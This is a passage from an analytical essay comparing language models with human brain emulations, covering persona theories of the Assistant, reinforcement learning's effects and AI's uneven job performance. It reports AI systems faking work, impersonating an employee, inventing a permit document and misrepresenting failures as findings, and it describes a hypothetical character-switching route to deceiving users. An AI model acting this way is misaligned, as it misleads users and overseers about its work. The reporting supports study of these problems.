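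A model's design seems to have surprisingly little effect on its brain-alignment score. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) found no significant difference between the scores of Falcon3-1B, a transformer, and Mamba-1.4B, which processes text by a different mechanism. If the score does not distinguish between these mechanisms, it is a poor guide to whether either model works like a brain.

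Some evidence points the other way. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well. These models did worse on language tasks, especially those involving meaning and grammar, so whatever models share with the brain helps them use language. But we would expect the same result if the shared part were knowledge of what words mean, since damaging that knowledge would hurt a model however it processed language.

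The current evidence that brains and models represent similar things is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they compute in similar ways. It is also far coarser than the standard for a brain emulation, in which each modelled neuron would have to do what the corresponding neuron in the original brain does. Each block in an fMRI scan contains hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and the fitted formula translates between the model and the brain.

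### What lies behind the character?

Even if the Assistant is thoroughly humanlike, the network that produces it may not be. One popular picture shows the network as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, holding up a smiling mask. On this view, the network has its own aims, possibly incomprehensible ones, and plays the Assistant because doing so serves them. It might stop playing the Assistant in an unfamiliar situation. Marks and colleagues contrast this with an "operating system" view, in which the network runs the Assistant as a simulation and has no aims, so any goals the Assistant pursues are the Assistant's alone.

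In 2023, the pseudonymous writer Robert_AIZI challenged the mask picture in *Why do we assume there is a "real" shoggoth behind the LLM?* He proposed that a language model is a giant pile of masks with no true identity underneath, and that a model playing a shoggoth would be no more authentic than one playing a friendly assistant. According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's history of the debate, Gwern replied that masks do not compute, so something beneath them must be doing the acting. Gwern is right that the network does the computing, but a system can compute a character's behaviour without wanting anything, just as a computer runs a chess program without caring who wins.

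Neural networks can acquire goal-directed behaviour without a persona. Some have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, starting from random weights and without seeing any human games. But Marks and colleagues expect post-training to work mostly by adapting existing characters, because that requires less change than building a new agent inside the network. They compare this to how evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands. They accept that this argument may weaken as developers use more reinforcement learning.

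Some behaviour counts against a strong version of the mask view. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the request "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat format, it treated the words as part of a computer file and continued with plausible technical data instead of a poem. It behaved like an ordinary base model, whereas an agent with aims of its own might be expected to pursue them even without the chat format.

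Other behaviour counts against the view that the network is a purely neutral engine. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user flipping a coin, which stopped just before the result. On heads, the user would ask for a harmless probability calculation, and on tails, for help poisoning a city's water. A neutral predictor should treat the coin as fair, and across many versions of the test the base model typically did. In this version, the post-trained model continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The Assistant's preferences affected what the network predicted the user would write, even though the Assistant was not speaking.

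Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test on open models, varying the order of the tasks and which side of the coin went with each. In base models, the probability of the harmless result stayed close to 50 percent. After post-training, it averaged 54 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and 83 percent in Qwen 2.5 14B, although one small Gemma model gave the harmful result a slightly higher probability. In a version of OLMo, the bias appeared when developers trained the model on preferences between chat answers, but it did not appear in a related model whose preference data compared the quality of reasoning. The harmful tasks that the Assistant rejected most strongly when asked directly tended to shift the coin's probabilities the most.

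Nguyen considers two explanations. The Assistant's character may have influenced the network's predictions about other people, which a slightly modified engine view can accommodate. Alternatively, training may have given the network itself preferences, leaving no neutral predictor underneath. Marks and colleagues add a third explanation, that the network has learned to tell stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like.

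In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for a common agent behind the characters a model plays. They found a direction in the activations that predicted which tasks the Assistant would choose, then tested the same direction while the model played other roles. The Assistant's preferences correlated at −0.15 with an evil character's, but the direction still predicted the evil character's choices, with a correlation of 0.24. When the researchers strengthened the direction, the evil character became more evil. So the characters seem to share some machinery for representing preferences, even though their preferences differ. The researchers found no clear sign of a set of preferences that persisted through every role. This fits the engine view better than the mask view, though the test would have missed an aim that never affected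 choices between ordinary tasks.

In Anthropic's workspace experiments, the patterns for "fictional" and "disclaimer" became active at the start of each turn when Claude played a character other than itself. This suggests another possibility, that the Assistant may be an actor playing the other role. The Assistant would still be a character that post-training shaped from human material. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical study of persona vectors, similarly treats the Assistant as a privileged persona rather than one role among many.

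### Observations that would separate the views

Nguyen proposes training models to have different characters and repeating the coin test. If each model's predictions matched its character, with a reckless character predicting reckless outcomes, for example, the bias would come from the installed character. A preference that stayed the same across characters would point to aims in the network itself. The evidence would be stronger if the preference also appeared in plain documents with no Assistant, had no obvious source in the training text, and led the model to act against the interests of the character it was playing.

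A router, Marks and colleagues' term for a simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks, is harder to detect. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Developers train it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the subject came up. Bob would not know the answer, so the system would deceive its users without either character lying.

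Researchers could train a detector on a model's activations while it plays characters who knowingly lie, then run the detector on a model that conceals information. If the detector responded, a character would probably be doing the deceiving. If it did not respond, but the activations showed a change of character just before each false denial, the deception would come from the selection of which character speaks, and studying the Assistant's psychology would not reveal it.

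## Does reinforcement learning turn an imitator into something else?

Marks and colleagues expect post-training mostly to adapt characters that a model learned from people, but they accept that heavier reinforcement learning could weaken this tendency. Unlike the pretraining loss, a verifiable reward depends only on the result, so the reward itself does not keep the model humanlike. A correct solution that no person would have thought of scores as high as a textbook one.

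### What the reward favours

When developers penalise the model for moving away from its starting probabilities, training tries to maximise

average reward − β × D(new‖old)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's new and old probabilities, and β again sets the strength of the penalty. At the best balance, shifting a little probability from one method of solving a problem to another brings no further gain. This happens when reward − β log(new/old) is the same for every method, which gives

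new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. This rule set the odds of "milk" and "lemon" in the earlier tea example.

Suppose a model uses a strange method on 1 percent of its attempts at a problem, and only that method gets the right answer. It earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. If β is 1, the strange method's weight rises from 0.01 to 0.027 while the rest stays at 0.99, so the method's share becomes 2.7 percent. If β is 0.1, its weight is multiplied by about 22,000 and its share becomes 99.6 percent.

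| Starting share of the strange method | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 69% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0003% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

During reinforcement learning, developers can penalize the model for moving away from the original imitator, though some don't. A strong penalty keeps the model's behavior close to that of the people it learned from, but with a weak one, the model can end up using only a method that almost nobody uses.

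The formula describes the ideal end of training, which real training may never reach because the model learns only from the attempts it makes. A method used in 1 percent of attempts appears in about 8 percent of groups of eight, and a one-in-a-million method almost never appears. The model therefore learns least from the problems it most needs to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that when every attempt at a problem fails, the average reward is 0, so each attempt is exactly average and the problem contributes nothing to training.

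### Go without human games

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go from its rules and from games against itself. The original AlphaGo had started by imitating expert players. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) pointed out that the new program had become superhuman after three days of self-play and was the strongest version yet. It had "entirely discarded" the opening patterns and tactics that people had built up over centuries, and it played better. He counted this as evidence against Hanson, who expected accumulated knowledge to hold back any sudden leap by a single system.

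Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was a simple, general tool that beats people at particular tasks, like the standard methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He said computer science had produced many such tools, and most real problems still needed complicated combinations of them. He thought success at Go was little evidence about whether one system could outdo the rest of the world at the full range of tasks in the economy.

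Go is unusually well suited to self-play. The whole board is visible, a program can play as many games as its computers allow, and the result of every game is clear. Some later game systems needed human data. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top human rank in the video game *StarCraft II* in 2019, began by imitating recorded human games. In the board game *Diplomacy*, where seven players negotiate alliances, programs that had practised only against themselves did badly among players who followed human conventions. Meta's Cicero (2022) learned from human games and was trained with a penalty, of the same form as the β penalty above, for straying from humanlike play. But OpenAI's system for *Dota 2*, another complex video game, beat the world champions in 2019 without training on human games.

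Human data helped most when there were too many possibilities to explore from scratch, or when success depended on other people's habits. Much of the work done with language has both features, which gives some support to Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge. But he was wrong about how machines would get that knowledge. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of both men's predictions, says Hanson thought Cyc, a database of facts entered by hand, was promising. Yudkowsky gave it almost no chance and was clearly right. By learning to predict text, language models acquired far more human knowledge than Cyc ever held.

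### Better odds or new abilities?

A language model that starts from human text might use reinforcement learning to discover new methods, as AlphaGo Zero did, or merely to choose more reliably among methods it already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then

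pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

In a made-up example, a base model occasionally solves each of two problems. After reinforcement learning, it nearly always solves one and never solves the other.

| Model | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but the base model can solve more problems if it has many.

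Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts at each problem. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 steadily fell. The researchers also read the base model's reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25, so lucky guesses did not explain the base models' success.

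They concluded that the training had sharpened abilities the base model already had, and that those abilities limited what the trained model could do. Distillation did add abilities, since a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, solved more problems than its own base model however many attempts the two were given. The small model had learned new patterns from R1, but R1 had itself gone through reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show where those patterns came from.

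Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced much of the gain from reinforcement learning to a small number of token choices. Reinforcement learning raised the first-attempt accuracy of a model with 4 billion weights from 10.0 to 19.3 percent on 120 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. They then let the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4 percent of positions. This recovered 90.5 percent of the improvement. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35 percent.

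Reinforcement learning did more than strengthen the base model's existing tendencies. Zhang and colleagues also tried making the base model's likelier solutions even more likely without using any reward, and this brought no consistent gain on the AIME problems. The reward favoured correct choices, including some that the base model would usually not have made. Each borrowed token also changed everything the base model wrote after it, and solutions became nearly twice as long.

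Other evidence for sharpening comes from lighter training or easier problems. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with a billion weights through 13 stages of training. They planted errors in worked solutions and tested how well a simple detector could find them from the model's activations. The detector did about equally well throughout, so the model had not developed a clearer internal sign of faulty reasoning. But there was little improvement to explain, since the model's first-attempt accuracy had risen only from 58.0 to 61.3 percent. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that a base model solved, within 64 attempts, all 29 problems that training seemed to have made solvable. But these problems were not very hard for the base model, which already solved them on 23.5 percent of single attempts.

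Longer or better-designed training gives different results. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language for puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 game about factories that sort robots. Neither the language nor the puzzles had appeared online. Their starting model failed every puzzle in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not help, because no attempt ever earned a reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, after which the model very occasionally solved a whole puzzle. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, its success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 training steps, then suddenly improved until the model solved every puzzle in the test set.

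In separate experiments with simulations of bouncing balls, training carried over to harder versions of the problems and to combinations of familiar features, but poorly to problems that needed a different kind of solution. Still, the *Manufactoria* result is hard to describe as the model choosing among solutions it already had.

Cai and colleagues also got past the base model's limit, with help from a stronger model. They found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, showed it a few of the stronger model's worked solutions, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Three rounds of this raised pass@256 an average of 9.8 percentage points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Some of that gain came from imitating the stronger model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that the order of training also matters.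 Reinforcement learning widened the range of problems a model could solve when researchers applied it directly to a partly pretrained network. If the model had first been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning only made it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

Reinforcement learning tends to produce the largest gains on tasks with many steps. *h1* (2025) joined simple mathematics problems into chains and trained a model on progressively longer ones. The trained model then beat the starting model on chains longer than any it had practised, even when each model had 128 attempts. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to search for information over many steps, and the trained model's best of two attempts beat the base model's best of sixteen.

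Part of the explanation is that small improvements in each step compound over a long task. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99.9 percent per step, it will succeed about nine times out of ten. Training has only sharpened the individual steps, but if the whole task is tested, even with hundreds of attempts, the model will seem to have gained a new ability. Much of the disagreement about sharpening is therefore about short problems, and it matters less for a model that works for hours.

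### How much of the training is reinforcement learning?

Between 2018 and 2023, developers improved language models mainly by scaling up pretraining. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says they have since shifted towards reinforcement learning. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from post-training.

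Anthropic released similar evidence on December 4, 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's o3 scored 149, while GPT-4.5, which had done better in pretraining, scored 137. The companies measure pretraining loss on different data, so the comparison among Claude models is more reliable.

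Few public figures show what share of training computing power goes to reinforcement learning. The marketing agency Digital Applied reports in *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) that Cursor, a maker of programming tools, disclosed that it had used more computing power on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model. Composer 1.5 is a specialised coding model, so its ratio may not be typical. Anthropic has given no breakdown for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, only a total of less than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

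Even an exact split would not show how much each stage had shaped the model. Pretraining on 10,000 tokens gives the network 10,000 correct answers to learn from, while a 10,000-token attempt at a problem gives it only a right-or-wrong result, with no indication of which step mattered. Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that the philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that models might learn a millionth as much from each unit of computing in reinforcement learning as they did in pretraining. Epoch AI responds in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* that there is little data on scaling and that methods have probably become much more efficient since the first reasoning models. Epoch also notes that reinforcement learning can enable a model to do tasks it previously could not do with any amount of computing at the time of use.

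### Ghosts, experience and a sprinkling of goals

In his short essay *The space of minds*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compares the pressures that shaped animals and language models. Evolution shaped animals to survive in a dangerous physical world among rivals and allies, where failing badly at almost any task could kill them. A language model gets most of its training signal from imitating human text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to work out what a task rewards, and commercial testing selects for answers that users like. Karpathy calls the result a "ghost" or "spirit", a thing made from human writing that did not grow up as an animal does. A brain emulation would have been shaped by the same pressures as animals, because it would be copied from a human brain.

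Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, thinks imitation is the wrong place to start. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that predicting what a person would say is different from predicting what will happen, and that a language model has no goal in the world by which to tell whether it was right. Animals learn by acting and observing the consequences. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, predicted that agents would soon learn mostly from their own experience. They cited AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 human proofs in a formal language and generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning.

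Training with verifiable rewards partly answers Sutton's objection, since the model acts and finds out whether it succeeded. But it usually can't keep learning after release, because its weights are fixed. AlphaProof also shows that imitation and reinforcement learning can work together, because human proofs gave it a starting point.

People also learn from results, so learning this way does not in itself make a mind inhuman. A brain emulation that practised chess for a subjective century might play unlike anyone alive, but it would still have a human brain's memory, attention and boredom. A language model has no such fixed machinery. Only its starting weights, any penalty for moving away from them, and the choice of tasks keep it near human ways of thinking.

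Steven Byrnes holds that current models have not moved far from those starting weights. In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he said that language models get most of their power from imitation, with reinforcement learning "sprinkling a little bit of consequentialism on top". By consequentialism he means choosing actions for their results. He cited research in which a base model given a thousand attempts could usually find the answer that a trained model found at once. Narrowing a thousand possibilities to one takes about ten bits of information:

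log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10

By comparison, a random network choosing among 100,000 tokens would have one chance in 10⁵⁰⁰ of writing a particular 100-token answer, or about 1,660 bits. By this measure, nearly all of the improvement over a random network comes from pretraining.

Byrnes acknowledged that researchers outside the leading companies may not know their latest methods. His figure also applies to one short problem. If a long task contains a hundred decisions and training adds ten bits to each, the total is a thousand bits, and the base model could not make up that difference in any practical number of attempts.

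He accepts that models can solve new problems that resemble ones in their training data, including most olympiad mathematics, but he doubts that they could accumulate knowledge as humanity has. He thinks that millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years with no new data would not invent new fields and build on them, because they would have to keep each discovery in their context window instead of absorbing it into their weights. If developers found a way to keep updating the weights indefinitely, they would need a rule for choosing which updates to keep. The rule would have to depend on results, because there would be no human text about knowledge that nobody had yet discovered. He expects choosing updates by their results to change the system's motives as well as its abilities.

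### The proofs of autumn 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result also implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which people had proved in three dimensions only the year before. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses these proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November.

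Nobody had written these proofs before, so no model could have copied them. At least in mathematics, they refute the claim that a system trained on human text cannot surpass the people who wrote it. They do not show what imitation alone could have achieved, because the leading models have all gone through extensive reinforcement learning. Mathematics is also ideal for that training, because a computer can reliably check any proof written in the formal language Lean, however strange the proof is.

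The proofs cannot settle the argument about sharpening either. If a proof takes 200 good choices in a row, and a base model makes each one half the time, the model will succeed about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts. It might already be able to make every choice, but nobody could confirm this by sampling.

The results are mixed evidence for Byrnes's view. He had said that models struggle more the further they go beyond what humans have explored, and these problems had defeated specialists for decades. But he had also allowed that a model might use existing knowledge to invent an important new concept. His firmer claim was that it could not spend months building further ideas on that concept without changing its weights, and a single proof, however difficult, does not test this. The models may also owe some of their success to breadth, since they have read about nearly every field of mathematics and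 can try combinations of techniques that no one person would know.

People have understood at least some of the recent AI proofs. Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that experts have read and understood an AI proof of a conjecture he co-authored about the limits of quantum computers. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song credited AI with the main ideas behind their fast new algorithm for connecting a network at the lowest cost, and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. The original needed editing, but people in the field could understand its ideas. The human-designed 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, by contrast, relied on a computer to check far more cases than anyone could read.

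A model may still find a readable proof through an unfamiliar process, as people often do. Developers also have reasons to publish versions that people can follow. But Lean does not require proofs to be readable, so a model trained only to produce proofs that Lean accepts could stop explaining its reasoning.

### Does the reasoning still read like human language?

Reasoning models write private notes before they answer, and an outcome reward does not depend on how those notes read. In the small models that outside researchers can examine, the language has changed more in style than in substance. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the base model began its solutions in about 16 different ways over 16 attempts, and the trained model in about three. The trained model wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per solution, up from 0.3 before training. Yue and colleagues measured how likely a base model was to produce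 the solutions written by its trained version. On the two problems they checked, those solutions were no less likely than the base model's own more typical ones.

Larger training runs have produced odder text. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained in 2025 by reinforcement learning without first showing it example solutions, mixed languages within its reasoning. DeepSeek reduced the mixing by adding a reward for keeping to one language, though this slightly lowered performance. In tests the same year, OpenAI's o3 sometimes used words such as "overshadow" and "marinade" in its private notes in ways that readers could not interpret. Most of the notes were still plain English, but their oddities had no obvious source in human writing.

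## Can a language model replace a worker as an em would?

An employer who wants to replace a worker needs a machine that can do the whole job. An em could do any desk work its original did. Language models can now prove theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades, but they do some parts of most desk jobs better than people and other parts badly, so they should change employment differently than ems would.

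### All or nothing

A good lawyer drafts contracts, but also notices when a client is holding something back, decides which of forty emails matter, and remembers what annoyed a particular judge last year. An em of that lawyer could do all of this. It would also keep learning, so after a year at a new firm it would know the firm's clients.

Ems cannot do any jobs until emulation works. After that, the same scanners, cell models and hardware work equally well for emulating lawyers, accountants and architects, and an em costs about the same to run whatever its profession. If running an em costs $80,000 a year at first and the cost halves every two years, ems would immediately undercut everyone who earns more than $80,000, and four years later everyone who earns more than $20,000.

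In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls ems an "all-or-nothing tech". He reasons that a new technology sweeps away an old one when its average advantage is large compared with how much that advantage varies from one use to another. Asphalt carries far more traffic than gravel because it is better on almost any busy road. If the advantage follows a bell curve with average *m* and spread *s*, then

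share of tasks the new technology wins = Φ(*m*/*s*)

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The table uses invented numbers. A small spread represents ems, which do every task about as well as the people they replace, and a large spread represents software with uneven abilities.

| Average advantage (*m*) | Small spread (*s* = 0.25) | Large spread (*s* = 2) |
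|---|---|---|
| −1 | under 0.01% | 31% |
| −0.5 | 2% | 40% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 60% |
| 1 | over 99.99% | 69% |

The same improvement raises the share of tasks that ems can do from almost none to almost all, and the share that the uneven software can do from about a third to about two-thirds.

Even ems might spread more slowly than this. A court would have to let an em practise law, and clients would have to trust it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no milestone in an AI company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, because people and organisations take time to adopt even powerful technologies. Hanson assumed strong competition and light regulation, which would shorten the delay.

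### Clean tasks and messy jobs

In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues coined the term "jagged frontier" in an experiment with 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it worked about 25 percent faster and produced better answers. On a business problem that looked no harder but was beyond the model's abilities, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. The consultants could not easily tell in advance which kind of task they had.

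Language models have since improved a great deal, but their abilities are still uneven. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin 2026) compares their results on messy tasks with their results on clean ones, which have clear instructions and a clear end point. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions, the best models beat experienced professionals about 40 percent of the time in September 2025. By July 2026, graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5 percent of the time, although by then the graders were AI systems.

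The company Andon Labs put an AI manager in charge of a real café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity and broadband. It also invented a floor plan for a permit application, impersonated an employee while seeking an alcohol licence, and ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Many cafés run by people also fail, and nobody ran a second café with a human manager for comparison, but few human managers would have made those mistakes.

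Office work gives similar results. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the standards that Epoch sets for its employees. Every one of the tasks would still have needed revision or rejection. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a major finding about the models it was testing. Epoch did drop one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time. Newer models also fell short, as Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

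### Whole paid projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring replacement, because it uses complete jobs that clients paid for. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

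新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results up to July 2026. The November figures come from Anthropic's comparisons, which the analyst Hinchcliffe (2026) cites in *The Looming Labor Cliff*.

| Reported | AI system | Projects a client would accept |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
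| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better models account for only part of this rise. In the July round, the testers added a second AI agent that checked each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. They also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, and the other models up to $50. An employer could make the same changes, so the higher scores are real, but they measure a model together with its tools and budget.

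The testers also tried replacing the human reviewers with AI, which overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a faked picture of a 3D model, which a reviewer could discover only by opening the model itself. This is a reason for caution about GDPval's recent scores, which also came from AI graders.

In programming, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, but this did not hold across the freelance projects. A client therefore cannot use how long a project would take a person to predict whether a model will manage it. With an em, the client could ask whether the original person could do the work.

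### Why the profile is uneven

Karpathy attributes the unevenness to a model's training data and tasks. Programmers publish their code, their mistakes and their arguments about how to fix them, while café managers write down little about how they decide what to order.

Reinforcement learning then widens the differences. Wiblin reports that METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, and many others have found that ability grows fastest where a system gets frequent feedback on whether it is succeeding. A program can test code within seconds, but a business strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and even then nobody may know why. AI companies have also worked hardest on coding, because programmers are expensive and better coding helps the companies build their next models.

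More attempts do not fill the gaps. METR measures how long a task takes a person when a model succeeds at it half the time. As a rule of thumb, the model always completes a third of such tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the middle group, its overall success rate is

⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × ½ + ⅓ × 0 = ½

With unlimited attempts, the success rate rises only to two-thirds. If each attempt at a task had an independent 50 percent chance of success, ten attempts per task would complete 99.9 percent of them.

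Most models also stop learning when their developers release them. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed scoring AI systems on ten broad human abilities, each worth 10 points. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. An average understates how much that zero matters in a job that needs all ten abilities. A commenter on the article by Hong and colleagues noted that GPT-5 gets about 24 percent on a score that penalises unevenness.

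Employers benefit greatly when workers learn on the job. METR's comparisons use programmers who are new to the software, and Wiblin thinks someone who works on it daily might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. An em would gain that familiarity the way its human original did, whereas a language model has to get it from notes and documents each time it starts work.

Still, the lack of continual learning may be less of an obstacle than it seems. In late 2025 many commentators thought agents would remain unreliable until they could learn continually. Within two months Claude Opus 4.5 was completing substantial programming projects, with no visible progress on continual learning. Larger training runs had made each step reliable enough for the model to finish them.

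### What the remaining tasks do to output

The parts of a job that a machine cannot do limit how much it can raise output. If AI makes a share *f* of a job's working time *k* times faster, and the worker needs as long as before for the rest, then

output per worker = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*)

with output before AI counted as 1. If the time for the automated tasks falls to zero, this becomes 1/(1 − *f*).

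| Share of working time affected | Ten times faster | Time falls to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times the output | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | no limit from the worker's time |

If a model does 80 percent of a lawyer's work instantly, the firm still needs a lawyer for the other 20 percent, so the lawyer's output can rise at most fivefold. At 95 percent, the limit is twentyfold. An em does 100 percent, so the firm needs no human lawyer. Language models reach each threshold at different times in different occupations, so by this calculation they should change the economy gradually, whereas ems would replace workers suddenly.

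Many people can still lose their jobs when change is gradual. If each lawyer produces twenty times as much and clients buy four times as much legal work, firms need only a fifth as many lawyers. The last step within an occupation can also be abrupt, because an employer who still needs a few people when a model does 95 percent of the work needs none when it does all of it. The freelance market that supplied the Remote Labor Index has not reached that point. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that projects involving AI had larger budgets.

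### Programmers as a test

Programming is a good test of this prediction because AI is unusually strong at writing code, while people still do much of the work that follows. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the estimated combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

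| What the developers produced | Output after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink at the stages where people have to review, combine and release the code. Demirer and colleagues summarise this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. In a simplified version of their model with one stage and equal weights,

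output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If human effort stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent.

Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps rose across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps did not. The apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them. Ems would face this limit too, since more programmers would not give customers more time to use apps. The shrinkage between code and releases is better evidence of a difference from ems, because an em programmer could also review code and manage a release.

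*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. After ten months, the number of pull requests per active developer was 2.09 times as high. By comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, the researchers attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI, though the true effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how heavily to use the tools. The gain was about 44 percent in newer codebases but only 12 percent, which was not statistically significant, in those that predated 2022. Knowledge of the company's old software probably matters more in the older codebases.

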